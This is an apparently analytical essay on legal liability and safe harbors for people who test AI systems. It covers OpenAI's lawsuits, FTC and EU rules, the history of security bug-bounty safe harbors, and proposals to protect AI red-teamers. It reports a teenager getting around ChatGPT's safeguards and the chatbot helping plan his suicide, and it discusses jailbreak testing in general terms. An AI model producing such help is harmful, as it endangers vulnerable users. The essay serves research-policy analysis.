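OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam had broken its rules by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI court filing cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT rule violations*. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* quotes the rule that users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times in about nine months. In a passage quoted by Futurism, the company wrote that if anything had caused his death, it was at least partly his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT".

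PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reported that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's response "disturbing" and objected that the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way it was built to work.

Under California law, misuse is a complete defense to a product claim only if it was unforeseeable, meaning so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have expected it. Foreseeable misuse may at most reduce the damages, in proportion to the user's share of the fault. If a jury set the damages at $10 million and assigned 30% of the fault to Adam and the rest to OpenAI, the company would owe $7 million.

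OpenAI would find it hard to call the misuse unforeseeable, because it prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm and ran software to detect it, so it had evidently considered the possibility. The contract may also be weak, because California lets minors cancel most of their contracts and gives their heirs the same right if they die. Even without a valid contract, OpenAI could argue that Adam got around the safeguards and that this contributed to his death.

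The referrals to help seem more useful to OpenAI than the terms, since they are evidence of what its product did to protect him. But the family can reply that a system which detected the danger a hundred times should have done more than repeat its advice.

No court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's use of its terms by early December 2026. California has coordinated many similar suits against the company as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). It is unclear whether the Raine case is among them. More suits followed in October. The advocacy organization Tech Justice Law (2026) helped bring one of them, a negligence claim over the death of a 15-year-old.

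### The New York Times and the accusation of hacking

OpenAI has also used its terms against a plaintiff that had been testing its models. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles to train AI models. As evidence, the newspaper attached 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing passages from its journalism.

In February 2024, OpenAI accused The New York Times of having "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products", in a passage reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024). OpenAI wrote that getting the results had required making tens of thousands of attempts and exploiting a bug. It added that the prompts "blatantly violate OpenAI's terms of use", according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025).

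However, none of the legal arguments in OpenAI's motion (2024) rested on a breach of those terms. The arguments concerned time limits, users' infringement, the removal of copyright notices, and a claim of unfair competition. JD Supra's commentary *OpenAI's Motion to Dismiss NY Times Lawsuit over ChatGPT* said the motion seemed designed more to influence public opinion than to narrow the dispute.

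The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI Defendants' Partial Motion to Dismiss* (2024) calls the hacking claim "as irrelevant as it is false." The newspaper said it had prompted the model with the first few words or sentences of its own articles, and had needed to only because OpenAI does not disclose its training data. This is a strong argument for letting outsiders test, because if a provider keeps the relevant facts secret and also forbids testing, a person it has wronged may have no way to find out.

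In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York allowed a claim that OpenAI had contributed to copyright infringement by its users to proceed in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025). OpenAI relied on an older case in which the only infringer a publisher could identify was its own lawyer. Stein found the newspaper's evidence stronger because the newspaper had more than 100 pages of examples and had also pointed to widely publicized infringement by other users. He did not discuss the terms of use in that part of the opinion. The alleged violation of those terms therefore didn't stop him from relying on the test results, though he did not rule that it never could.

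Stein also found it plausible that OpenAI had reason to investigate what its users were doing. The newspaper had complained to the company in April 2023, months before it sued. He noted that Sony had no further contact with the people who bought its video recorders, whereas a chatbot company deals with its users each time they send a prompt. A provider with this much contact will find it hard to claim that it didn't know how people use its product.

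The Supreme Court then made knowledge much less important in copyright cases. In *Cox v. Sony*, record companies sued an internet provider for continuing to serve customers it knew were pirating music. The Court held in March 2026 that a provider is responsible for its customers' piracy only if it intended them to use its service that way. To prove intent, plaintiffs must show that the provider actively encouraged infringement or offered a service with no other significant use. In *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (June 2026), The New York Times asked to drop its claim over users' infringement, and OpenAI did not object.

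Both sides asked Stein in September to decide the main dispute, over training, without a trial. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), a ruling was expected in the coming months, and a trial was possible in 2027.

### When tolerance becomes evidence of carelessness

People who sue a provider for negligence generally have to prove that it owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury. The injury must also be of a kind that the provider could have foreseen. They do not have to prove that the provider intended any harm. Evidence that the provider knew about misuse can help to prove that the injury was foreseeable, and evidence that it tolerated the misuse can help to prove that its response was unreasonable.

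A tester's waiver defense depends on what the company actually knew, but in a negligence case it can be enough that the company should have known. A flag that no employee opened is therefore weak evidence of waiver but can be good evidence of negligence.

The American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula in 1947. A person is careless if he omits a precaution for which

*B < PL,*

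where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a provider could spend $3 million a year on reviewing self-harm flags and thereby prevent 80 serious injuries, each with a loss of $1 million. It would be careless not to, because the review would avert $80 million of harm. Courts rarely do this arithmetic, and the formula works only if someone can estimate how many injuries a review would prevent.

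A provider takes little legal risk when it ignores a hobbyist who jailbreaks a chatbot out of curiosity, since he injures nobody. The risk comes from tolerating violations that hurt people, or from failing to separate the dangerous cases from the harmless ones.

Courts have begun to apply negligence law to chatbots but have decided little. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let negligence claims proceed against Character.AI, which ran an AI companion service, over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The company and the boy's family agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company had taken reasonable care.

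### When a promise to enforce is deceptive

A provider can also face liability for exaggerating how well it enforces its rules. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's test, a practice is deceptive if it involves a claim or omission that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and that matters enough to affect their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

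A rule such as "you may not jailbreak our chatbot" is an instruction to users, but it can still mislead them, because a reasonable person may well take it to mean that somebody enforces it. "We ban people who jailbreak our chatbot" is easier to prove false because it is a claim about what the company does. In September 2025, Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, agreed to pay Utah $5 million to settle a case brought by the state and the FTC. They alleged that the company had told users that child abuse material was "strictly prohibited" while doing little to block it.

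The FTC has applied the deception test to AI companies mostly over claims about performance. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the agency alleged that it was only 53% accurate on general text. Under a 2025 settlement, Workado may not make such claims without evidence. That September, the FTC also ordered seven companies with chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they monitor and enforce compliance with their own rules. The orders did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing, but they show that the FTC considers how companies enforce their rules to be part of its remit.

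On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. Bernard and Hendrix say the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The complaints cite guardrails that are easy to circumvent, the age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app, and a pledge of computing power for safety research that it allegedly did not keep. No court appears to have ruled on these claims yet. If they succeed, a provider that has told parents its product is safe will get little protection from terms that forbid a long list of uses.

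### Europe's duty to enforce fairly

American law gives most users no general right to fair enforcement of a company's terms, but the EU's Digital Services Act gives them one on the services it covers. Article 14 requires these services to explain in clear language what restrictions they place on information that users provide and how they moderate it, including by algorithm and human review. The services must apply and enforce these restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with regard for users' fundamental rights.

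Article 14 of the EU's Digital Services Act does not require a provider to punish every violation, and the act forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor. A provider could still warn a hobbyist and ban a fraudster for similar jailbreaks, because a proportionate response depends on the harm. It would have more trouble defending a ban on one researcher if it had spared another who ran the same tests, unless it could give an objective reason. Terms that let a company close an account for any reason or none are also hard to reconcile with Article 14.

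The article's reach is less certain. It applies to intermediary services, which transmit, store or help people find information from others, whereas a chatbot writes most of its answers itself. In August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, which brings at least its search function under the act. Anthropic seems to accept that the act covers some of its services, since it already publishes a transparency report under it.

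Even for a covered service, the article applies only to restrictions on what users provide. That seems to include prompts and uploaded files, so the article probably covers a ban for jailbreaking, but probably not one for opening fake accounts or reselling access. Regulators can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the act, but a researcher who has lost her account may wait a long time for a regulator to look into her case.

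Article 14 also does little for people injured by a chatbot's answers. The EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talked with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left. A revised directive on defective products, which covers software, is due to apply to products sold from December 9, 2026. It does not let companies exclude their liability by contract, so a provider could not do so through its terms.

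### Stricter enforcement, vaguer promises or less monitoring

Liability could lead a provider to enforce its terms more strictly, but it could also lead the provider to avoid looking for violations. The table continues the invented example of the self-harm flags. Without any review, 100 users a year suffer a serious injury, and a court that holds the provider liable awards $1 million. We assume that liability is more likely when the provider's records contain a flag.

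| Invented policy | Injuries | Chance of liability for each | Expected damages | Cost of monitoring | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 100 | 5% | $5 million | $0 | $5 million |
| Software flags, but nobody reviews them | 100 | 20% | $20 million | $1 million | $21 million |
| Software flags, and staff review and act | 20 | 20% | $4 million | $3 million | $7 million |

Collecting flags and ignoring them is by far the worst policy for the provider. Not monitoring at all is $2 million cheaper than proper review, even though review would prevent 80 injuries. Review becomes the cheapest policy once a provider that doesn't monitor has more than a 7% chance of being held liable because a reasonable provider would have monitored. The law therefore rewards ignorance only if courts rarely decide that a provider should have known.

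Lawsuits also give providers a reason to keep fewer records. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that a judge in the newspaper's case ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chat logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that another order covered 88 million outputs from before OpenAI installed a filter against reproducing protected texts. A company that deleted its logs sooner would have less to hand over, though courts can punish it for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit. It would also lose the records it needs to find misusers or defend itself. For example, OpenAI would have struggled to count its 100 referrals to help without Adam Raine's conversations.

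It costs a provider less to make its promises vaguer than to do either more or less review. A company that says it "may" act on violations has promised very little, so it is hard to prove that it broke its word. But providers also need parents, schools and businesses to trust their products, which takes more specific claims that regulators can test.

Providers have good reason to enforce strictly where users may die or hurt others, since those cases attract lawsuits, and to stay vague about everything else. That mix is the most likely result, but we don't yet know whether providers are responding this way, because they rarely explain why they changed a rule or a threshold.

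Congress may also change the incentives. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Developers would then have more reason to prevent such actions, and their terms would be less useful as a defense because those third parties may never have accepted them.

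Stricter enforcement on self-harm would also affect researchers. Someone who sends a chatbot fifty questions to test whether it protects suicidal teenagers produces a transcript much like one from a teenager in danger. After the Raine case, a provider has more reason to interrupt such an account quickly, without waiting to see whether the user is a researcher.

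## How safe harbors developed in security research

Security researchers worked for decades under the kind of uncertainty that AI testers face now. A software company might thank one person for reporting a flaw and take legal action against the next. In 2005, Michael Lynn planned to describe a flaw in Cisco's internet routers at the Black Hat security conference. Cisco obtained a court order to have his slides removed from the conference materials, according to Cybereason's *Malicious Life Podcast*. When he gave the talk anyway, Cisco and the security company ISS sued him. A lawyer who had been in the audience helped him settle.

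### A bug bounty without rules

Bug bounties seemed to solve this problem, since a company that pays for reports evidently wants them. In August 2017, the Chinese drone maker DJI announced a bounty of $100 to $30,000, depending on the flaw's severity (Meyer, *Drone-Maker DJI Wants You to Find Its Weak Spots*, 2017). But DJI published no rules about which systems people could test. The researcher Kevin Finisterre had to ask whether its servers were included, according to his account in *Don’t mess with bug bounty hunters, DJI full infrastructure compromise* (sUAS News, 2017).

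Two weeks later Finisterre still had no answer. On September 26 he found that DJI's developers had left the keys to some of its cloud storage in public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. DJI replied the next day that the bounty covered "all the security issues in firmware, application and servers". He spent a few hours checking what the keys exposed and found customers' passports, driver's licenses and flight logs.

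After he sent in his report, a DJI employee told him that the servers were not in scope. According to Techdirt's *Drone-Maker DJI Offers Bug Bounty Program, Then Threatens Bug-Finder With The CFAA* (2017), the bounty program still informed him on September 28 that he had won the top prize of $30,000. Nearly a month later, DJI sent him a contract that gave him no protection from legal action and, in his view, threatened his freedom of speech and his right to work. While he was trying to negotiate, DJI's legal department in China warned him that he might face charges under the CFAA, the US hacking law, according to SecurityWeek. Having a lawyer fix the contract would have cost several thousand dollars. He gave up the money and published his findings in November.

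DJI then called him a "hacker", announced it was investigating unauthorized access to a server, and accused him of refusing standard terms and threatening the company. Yet DJI had put the servers in scope by email, and in the same email had said it would pay another researcher for reporting leaked source code.

A published scope would have settled whether the bounty program covered the servers. A sentence authorizing the tests would have weakened the CFAA threat, and if Finisterre had seen the contract in August, he could have declined it before doing any work. DJI's complaint is stronger on personal data, although it had no rule about that either. Finisterre had searched the exposed files for government and military addresses to judge how serious the leak was. IBM (2025) tells testers to stop as soon as they have confirmed a flaw or come across personal data. Under a rule like IBM's, DJI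 could reasonably have paid for the discovery of the keys and still objected to the search.

### From bounty contracts to a standard clause

Amit Elazari, then a doctoral student in law at Berkeley, had described the problem a few weeks before DJI announced its bounty. In an article for the security company Tripwire, she previewed a survey of dozens of bounty programs' terms. Companies often required hackers to obey all applicable laws but never authorized them to access the systems they were supposed to test. Access without authorization is illegal under the CFAA, so hackers could not do the work a company had invited without breaking its terms. Some programs also left in force license agreements that forbade reverse engineering the software.

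Elazari (2018), in *Private Ordering Shaping Cybersecurity Policy*, counted more than 120,000 hackers in bug bounty programs and argued that the programs' contracts often shifted legal risk onto them. She still considered bounties a step forward, because they let people sell their findings legally while legislators and courts struggled with overbroad hacking laws. She proposed better-drafted contracts and wanted companies to compete on the quality of their terms.

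Dropbox, the file-storage company, adopted a safe harbor early. In *Protecting Security Researchers* (Evans, 2018), published that March, its head of security announced a new vulnerability disclosure policy, which set out the company's rules for testing its systems and reporting flaws. Dropbox declared that research within the policy was authorized under the CFAA and promised not to sue over such research, even if the researcher broke a rule by accident. It also promised not to bring claims under the DMCA, the copyright law that forbids circumventing access controls. Elazari had lobbied for that promise, according to CyberScoop's *Dropbox revamps vulnerability disclosure policy, with hopes that other companies follow suit*.

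Dropbox asked researchers to give it reasonable time to fix a flaw before they published it, but did not claim a veto over publication. In the headline of *Dropbox has some genuinely great security reporting guidelines* (2018), Boing Boing objected that the company still "reserves the right to jail you if you disagree". Only a court can jail anyone, so the headline exaggerates Dropbox's power, but the company did keep its legal options against people who deliberately broke its rules.

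Dropbox let anyone copy its text. Later in 2018, Elazari's work contributed to disclose.io, a project that publishes free templates in several languages. The templates combine authorization under hacking laws, an exemption from anti-circumvention laws, an exemption from conflicting terms of service, and a statement of support for researchers. The project asks companies to change this wording as little as possible, so that a researcher who has read it once knows roughly what to expect elsewhere. diostatus (2026), an audit of large companies' disclosure policies, quotes Procter & Gamble's policy, which contains the first three protections in wording very close to the template's.

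The US government then required most of its civilian agencies to adopt such policies. Fewer than ten of them had a disclosure program when PubKGroup reported on plans for an order. In September 2020, CISA, the agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity, issued Binding Operational Directive 20-01, which gave agencies 180 days to publish a policy. Each policy had to list the systems in scope and the permitted tests, explain how to send a report, and promise not to pursue legal action over good-faith efforts to follow the policy. The agency itself decides which research qualifies, because the promise covers only research "that the agency concludes" was such an effort, according to the text quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* strongly recommends that agencies copy its authorization section unchanged.

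HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organizations, launched a standard clause, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, in November 2022 (HackerOne, 2022). In its guidance from that time, HackerOne said it expected the clause to become the default eventually. In the 2026 revision, HackerOne turns the clause on for every new program, and a company that doesn't want it has to ask HackerOne to remove it. HackerOne kept the same definition of good-faith research and added a separate clause for AI systems.

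### The clause, line by line

HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* fits on one page. Finisterre's case is a useful test of what each part would do.

**Authorization.** The company declares good-faith research to be "authorized activity". This protects researchers more than a promise not to sue, because prosecutors can bring charges even if the company doesn't want them to, but a hacking charge is hard to sustain when the computer's owner gave permission in advance. If DJI had included its servers in such an authorization, it could still have argued that Finisterre went too far, but not that it had never allowed anyone to test them.

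**Waiver of conflicting terms.** The company waives "any relevant restriction" in its terms of service or acceptable use policy that conflicts with good-faith research, which removes the contradiction Elazari found. This gives a tester a much firmer defense than arguing that the company waived a rule by failing to enforce it, because the tester can cite the written waiver and doesn't have to prove what the company knew.

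The company promises not to sue or report the researcher, including for bypassing the technical measures that protect the systems in scope. DJI's letter about CFAA charges would have broken this promise if Finisterre's work met the conditions.

If a third party sues a researcher, the company will "take steps to make known" that the researcher acted in good faith. That could be valuable evidence, but the company doesn't promise to pay for a lawyer.

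**Conditions.** The researcher must make a good-faith effort to follow the program's guidelines, so she shouldn't lose the protection over an honest mistake. The research must also be solely for testing or fixing a security flaw, avoid harm, and serve mainly to improve security or safety. This is almost the definition in the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy. The clause applies only "while this program is active". That could matter because a researcher might not know whether a paused program still counts as active, and pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found that 135 of 590 programs on the platform had paused submissions.

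A company's safe harbor cannot authorize research on other companies' infrastructure. DJI kept its files on Amazon's cloud, so no safe harbor clause from DJI would have bound Amazon.

Under HackerOne's guidance, a company also should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, or withdraw protection afterwards. If the two sides disagree, they should look to "common security research best practices". But nobody is responsible for settling the dispute, so a stubborn company could still force a researcher to make her case in court.

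The clause also doesn't promise to keep her account open. Waiving the acceptable use policy removes one reason to close the account, but a company can still close it if its terms let it end access for any reason. Some security policies do cover accounts, including Walmart's, which diostatus (2026) quotes in an audit.

| Policy | Authorizes testing | Waives conflicting terms | Promises no legal action | Promises to keep accounts open |
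|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne's standard clause | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dropbox, 2018 | Yes | Not in its summary | Yes | Not in its summary |
| IBM, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Walmart, 2026 | Not explicitly | No | Yes | Yes |

In the terms used for AI, Walmart offers security researchers a technical safe harbor, which protects them from losing their accounts, and a partial legal one. Losing a Walmart account matters little to a security researcher, which may be why few other companies mention account protection. An AI tester would probably value that protection most.

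### Adoption, reports and remaining threats

The standard clause has spread, but most companies still have not adopted it. In May 2026, pwnkit could see 590 HackerOne programs from an ordinary researcher's account, and 171 of them (29%) had the clause. pwnkit makes an automated testing tool, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but this figure comes from a yes-or-no setting on each program.

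Among the first 37 companies on the US list that diostatus published in June 2026, three had a full safe harbor, seven had a partial one, and eleven had no policy that the auditors could read. The grades may be somewhat too harsh. diostatus graded Microsoft as having no safe harbor, although the passage it quoted in support mentions a document called "Microsoft Bounty Legal Safe Harbor". Another survey, this week in security's *Dozens of America's largest companies have no simple way to report*, found that 65 of the 100 largest US companies had a disclosure policy or a bounty, and 30 had no clear way to report a flaw.

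Some companies still accept reports of security flaws while forbidding the work that produces them. UnitedHealth Group's policy gives an address for reporting flaws but prohibits hacking and active scanning. Verizon invites reports but writes that it does not "endorse, solicit, or request independent testing", which is close to OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing.

Organizations that invite testing can receive many reports. The Pentagon has had a disclosure policy since 2016. According to the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Bug Bytes April 2026* (2026), 5,749 researchers had taken part by April 2026, and staff had processed 33,086 actionable reports out of 59,698 vulnerabilities submitted. Legal protection does not explain all of this, because the Pentagon introduced its promise of legal protection along with an address for reports and staff to read them. People who would have tested anyway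 may have had nowhere to send their reports before.

Measuring the effect of a safe harbor requires programs that added the clause and changed nothing else. Suppose such programs went from 40 valid reports a year to 60, while similar programs without the clause went from 40 to 54. Only 6 of the 20 extra reports could then be due to the clause. Researchers could use HackerOne's change of default to make this comparison, since programs that opened shortly before and after it should otherwise be much alike. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

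The best evidence that protecting researchers helps get flaws found and fixed comes from a smaller case, at Dropbox. The company added protection for researchers to its supplier contracts, which let it include those suppliers in its hacking events. At one event, participants found a flaw that could have let an attacker run code on a supplier's system, and the supplier quickly fixed it (Dropbox's *Towards better vendor security assessments*). Dropbox could hardly have invited people to attack that system without the supplier's permission, but one-off permission for the event might have worked as well as the contract terms.

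A safe harbor brings in reports without supplying the staff to read them, so more reports are not always better. The volunteers who maintain Node.js, a widely used programming tool, received over 30 reports between December 15 and January 15 and could not keep up with the low-quality ones. They began to require a minimum reputation score on HackerOne, and since February 2026 newcomers without a score have had to contact them another way (Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026)). AI increases the number of both good and bad reports. *Policy Pulse* (2026), disclose.io's newsletter, states that an Anthropic program found 6,202 serious flaws in open-source software, and that some maintainers asked the program to slow down.

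The spread of safe harbors has not ended legal threats. Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "disclosure"*, quotes an account of two researchers, Omo and Rowley, who found ways to open electronic safe locks made by Securam. When they planned to present their work at the Defcon conference in 2024, the company warned that it would refer the matter to its lawyers "for trade libel". They waited a year and went ahead only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gave them free legal help. Researchers who give in to such threats usually stay quiet, so it is hard to tell whether the threats have become rarer.

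In July 2026, five cybersecurity bodies from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan jointly advised software makers to adopt safe-harbor language and to drop secrecy agreements that stop researchers from ever publishing. The advice changed no hacking law, and after two decades a researcher's protection still depends largely on which company's product she tests.

### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

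A company with a generous policy on security research may still treat other research differently. Meta, Facebook's parent company, is one of the three companies in the audit with a full safe harbor. It treats tests of in-scope systems as authorized under the CFAA, gives up DMCA claims and waives conflicting terms. Facebook had been paying for reports of security flaws for about ten years when, in August 2021, it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising.

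Their project, the NYU Ad Observatory, relied on volunteers who installed a browser extension that copied the ads they saw and Facebook's explanation of why they had seen them. Facebook's public archive of political ads left out much of the information on how advertisers had targeted them. The volunteers' data helped fill that gap and also revealed political ads that Facebook had failed to label. Facebook had ordered the researchers to stop in October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, because its terms forbade automated data collection.

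Facebook defended the suspensions on privacy grounds and cited its obligations under a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The company had good reason to be careful, since an academic's app had earlier supplied the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica with data on millions of users without their consent. But an FTC official wrote to Facebook that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and the company acknowledged that the settlement had not required the suspensions. The researchers replied that their extension collected information about ads and advertisers, not about volunteers' friends.

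HackerOne's clause would not have protected the researchers, because they were not looking for a security flaw and Facebook punished them by closing their accounts, not by suing. The extension kept working on volunteers' computers, but the researchers lost the Facebook tools they used for other studies, including work on vaccine misinformation.

A company that receives a report of a security flaw can fix it before criminals find it, so it has a reason to protect the person who reports it. It gains much less from evidence that it mislabels political ads, and may lose customers or face an investigation. That probably explains why companies voluntarily adopted safe harbors for security research but rarely offered the same protection to people who study their conduct. Some AI testing, such as finding a jailbreak that criminals could use, resembles security research. Measuring whether a chatbot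 favors one political party is much closer to the Ad Observatory's work, and providers are unlikely to protect it for the same reasons.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Even for the AI flaws that companies want to hear about, the security model needs some changes, because the flaws themselves are different.

A leaked key works every time, but a jailbreak may work only sometimes. If a prompt succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

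*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.*

Suppose a prompt makes a chatbot write a phishing email 2% of the time. A tester who tries it 100 times has an 87% chance of seeing it work at least once. A company employee who tries it ten times to check the tester's report has an 82% chance of seeing it fail every time, and may reject the report as false. Authorization and the promise not to sue work just as well for such flaws, but the rules on proof have to change. A report should give the number of attempts and successes, and the company should repeat the test often enough to check them.

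IBM's rule that testers may use an exploit only as far as necessary to confirm a flaw is also a poor fit for AI testing. One success confirms that a prompt can work, but estimating a 2% success rate to within one percentage point takes about 750 attempts. A provider could allow for this by agreeing to a set number of prompts, much as some bug bounties limit the speed of automated scanning.

Many AI flaws also lack a clean fix. DJI could make its keys useless by revoking them, but a provider that trains a model to refuse a phishing prompt may find that a reworded version still works. It is then unclear when the flaw counts as fixed, which is a problem for policies that tie publication to a fix. IBM recommends waiting until at least 30 days after a fix is public, but some jailbreaks might never be fixed. Dropbox's principle that a company should not be able to "take forever" suits AI flaws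 better, because it allows for a deadline even if the flaw remains.

Publishing a jailbreak that still works can help criminals. Security researchers have the same problem with products that are hard to repair, such as locks already installed in safes. When Omo and Rowley finally spoke about Securam's locks, they described the weakness but withheld the technical detail others would need to copy the method. An AI tester could likewise publish how often a safeguard fails and on what subjects, and keep the prompts private. Other researchers would then find it harder to check her results, unless she shared the prompts with a few of them in confidence.

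A jailbreak found on one company's chatbot may work on several others, but each safe harbor binds only the company that adopted it. If five providers each had a 29% chance of offering one, the rate among HackerOne's programs, and decided independently, a researcher who tested all five would have full protection about once in 500 cases. Security researchers know this problem from software components that many products share, but a component's maintainer can often write one fix for everyone, whereas each AI provider has to change its own model. Standard wording would make the legal side much easier because researchers could follow one set of conditions everywhere, but no provider would be obliged to adopt it.

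Companies that build products on someone else's model face a similar problem. A travel company, for example, may welcome tests of its chatbot but cannot waive its model provider's terms. One possible solution, based on Dropbox's approach to its suppliers, is to write permission for good-faith testing into the contract between the two companies. A small travel company would have less bargaining power over a large AI provider than Dropbox had over its suppliers, so the provider would probably have to offer that permission itself.

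A security researcher can usually prove a flaw with little intrusion, for instance by breaking into a second account of her own instead of a stranger's. Proving a flaw in an AI system often means producing harmful text, since someone testing whether a chatbot writes racist abuse has to make it write some. So besides the usual list of systems in scope, the provider has to specify which kinds of output a tester may produce. It could allow phishing emails and insults, require permission for instructions that could help someone build a weapon, and forbid material that is illegal to possess.

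The definition of good faith also needs to cover flaws outside security, such as racist answers. The duty to avoid harm carries over with little change. IBM's rule that testers stop when they encounter personal data still makes sense when a chatbot reveals another customer's conversation, because the tester needs only one example to report the leak.

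## Safe harbors and bug bounties for AI red-teamers

In their 2024 audit of seven AI companies, Longpre and colleagues proposed protecting people who test for racist answers as well as people who look for leaked keys. They widened the Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research to include any model behavior that a company's usage policy normally forbids. They asked companies to adopt a legal and a technical safe harbor and drafted wording for both.

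### The 2024 proposal

The legal safe harbor closely follows the clauses used in security research and covers anyone who keeps to the company's disclosure policy. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition was that the company should not be the sole judge of who acted in good faith. A company with that power could withdraw protection from a researcher whose paper embarrassed it.

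Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and would not restrict research on the grounds that it might hurt the company. It would also hear appeals and restore accounts it had wrongly closed. The promise of reasonable efforts is weaker than the promise to restore accounts, because a company can make reasonable efforts and still ban a researcher by mistake. The auditors argued that without this kind of protection, honest researchers avoid the flaws that malicious users are already exploiting.

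The company would still need to know who the researchers are. One option is for universities and nonprofits to approve their own researchers, who would use API keys traceable to the organization, and to answer for any misuse. Meta had already used a similar arrangement to share social media data with outside researchers through the University of Michigan. The company would no longer choose the researchers, but it could still accept only a few partner organizations or leave out its critics, as the auditors acknowledged. A university that takes the blame for misuse may also turn down unusual projects that a company would have tolerated.

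The other option is to review cases after a suspension, ideally with independent reviewers and published criteria. This would help people without an institution, but they would be locked out while they waited.

### Reporting a flaw to every company it affects

A year later, some of the same researchers wrote about what happens after someone finds a flaw. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) summarize the 34-author paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They write that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer about a flaw that also affects other developers.

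Their first remedy is a standard report that identifies the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies the flaw violates. For harmful outputs, the report should also include how often they appear.

Companies would accept these reports through a dedicated program covering safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Researchers could stay anonymous and still answer questions while the company reproduced and fixed the flaw. Many companies offer only an email address, which makes this difficult.

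The paper also proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass each report to everyone who might need to act, including model developers and the sites that host models. A researcher often can't do this herself, because companies build models into products without telling the public which model they use.

A center would make reporting easier but could not make the companies fix flaws faster. Suppose five companies' models share a jailbreak, and each company independently has an 80% chance of fixing it within 90 days. The chance that all five meet the deadline is about 33%, so somebody would often have to choose between extending the deadline and publishing while at least one model was still exposed.

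Telling more companies also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient had a 2% chance of leaking the method, the risk of a leak would be about 10% with five recipients and 55% with 40. For the most dangerous flaws, the center might do better to send the method only to companies that can fix the flaw and a general warning to the rest.

For now, researchers mostly have to contact each company themselves. In a disclosure program it has since closed, Anthropic (2026) asked them to send a separate report to every affected company. In its current bounty policy, Anthropic removes one obstacle by promising never to restrict reports of similar flaws to other organizations.

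### HackerOne's clause for AI research

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard clause that its customers can adopt. It resembles the legal half of the 2024 proposal. Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, good-faith AI research means testing, evaluating or correcting a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". Testing a model for racist answers therefore qualifies, even if nobody would call such an answer a security flaw. HackerOne's guidance also includes attempts to bypass a model's safety measures.

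The company's security clause protects only people who test "solely" to find or fix flaws. The AI clause omits that word, which should reassure a researcher who also wants to publish a paper, but she must still use her findings mainly to make the system or its users safer or more secure. That requirement may not cover an audit of an AI tool that unfairly rejects older job applicants, because the employer is the user and the applicants are the ones harmed. An auditor could argue that a discriminatory tool is unsafe, but the wording allows the company to disagree.

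A company that adopts the safe harbor clause authorizes good-faith research and exempts it "on a limited basis" from terms that would interfere with it. If OpenAI adopted the clause, a good-faith tester accused of breaking the ban on unsolicited safety testing could cite the exemption. She would still have to obey unrelated rules, such as a ban on reselling access.

The company promises not to sue or report the researcher, as in the security clause. If someone else sues her, the company will make it known that she acted in good faith, but only if she asks and it has the information.

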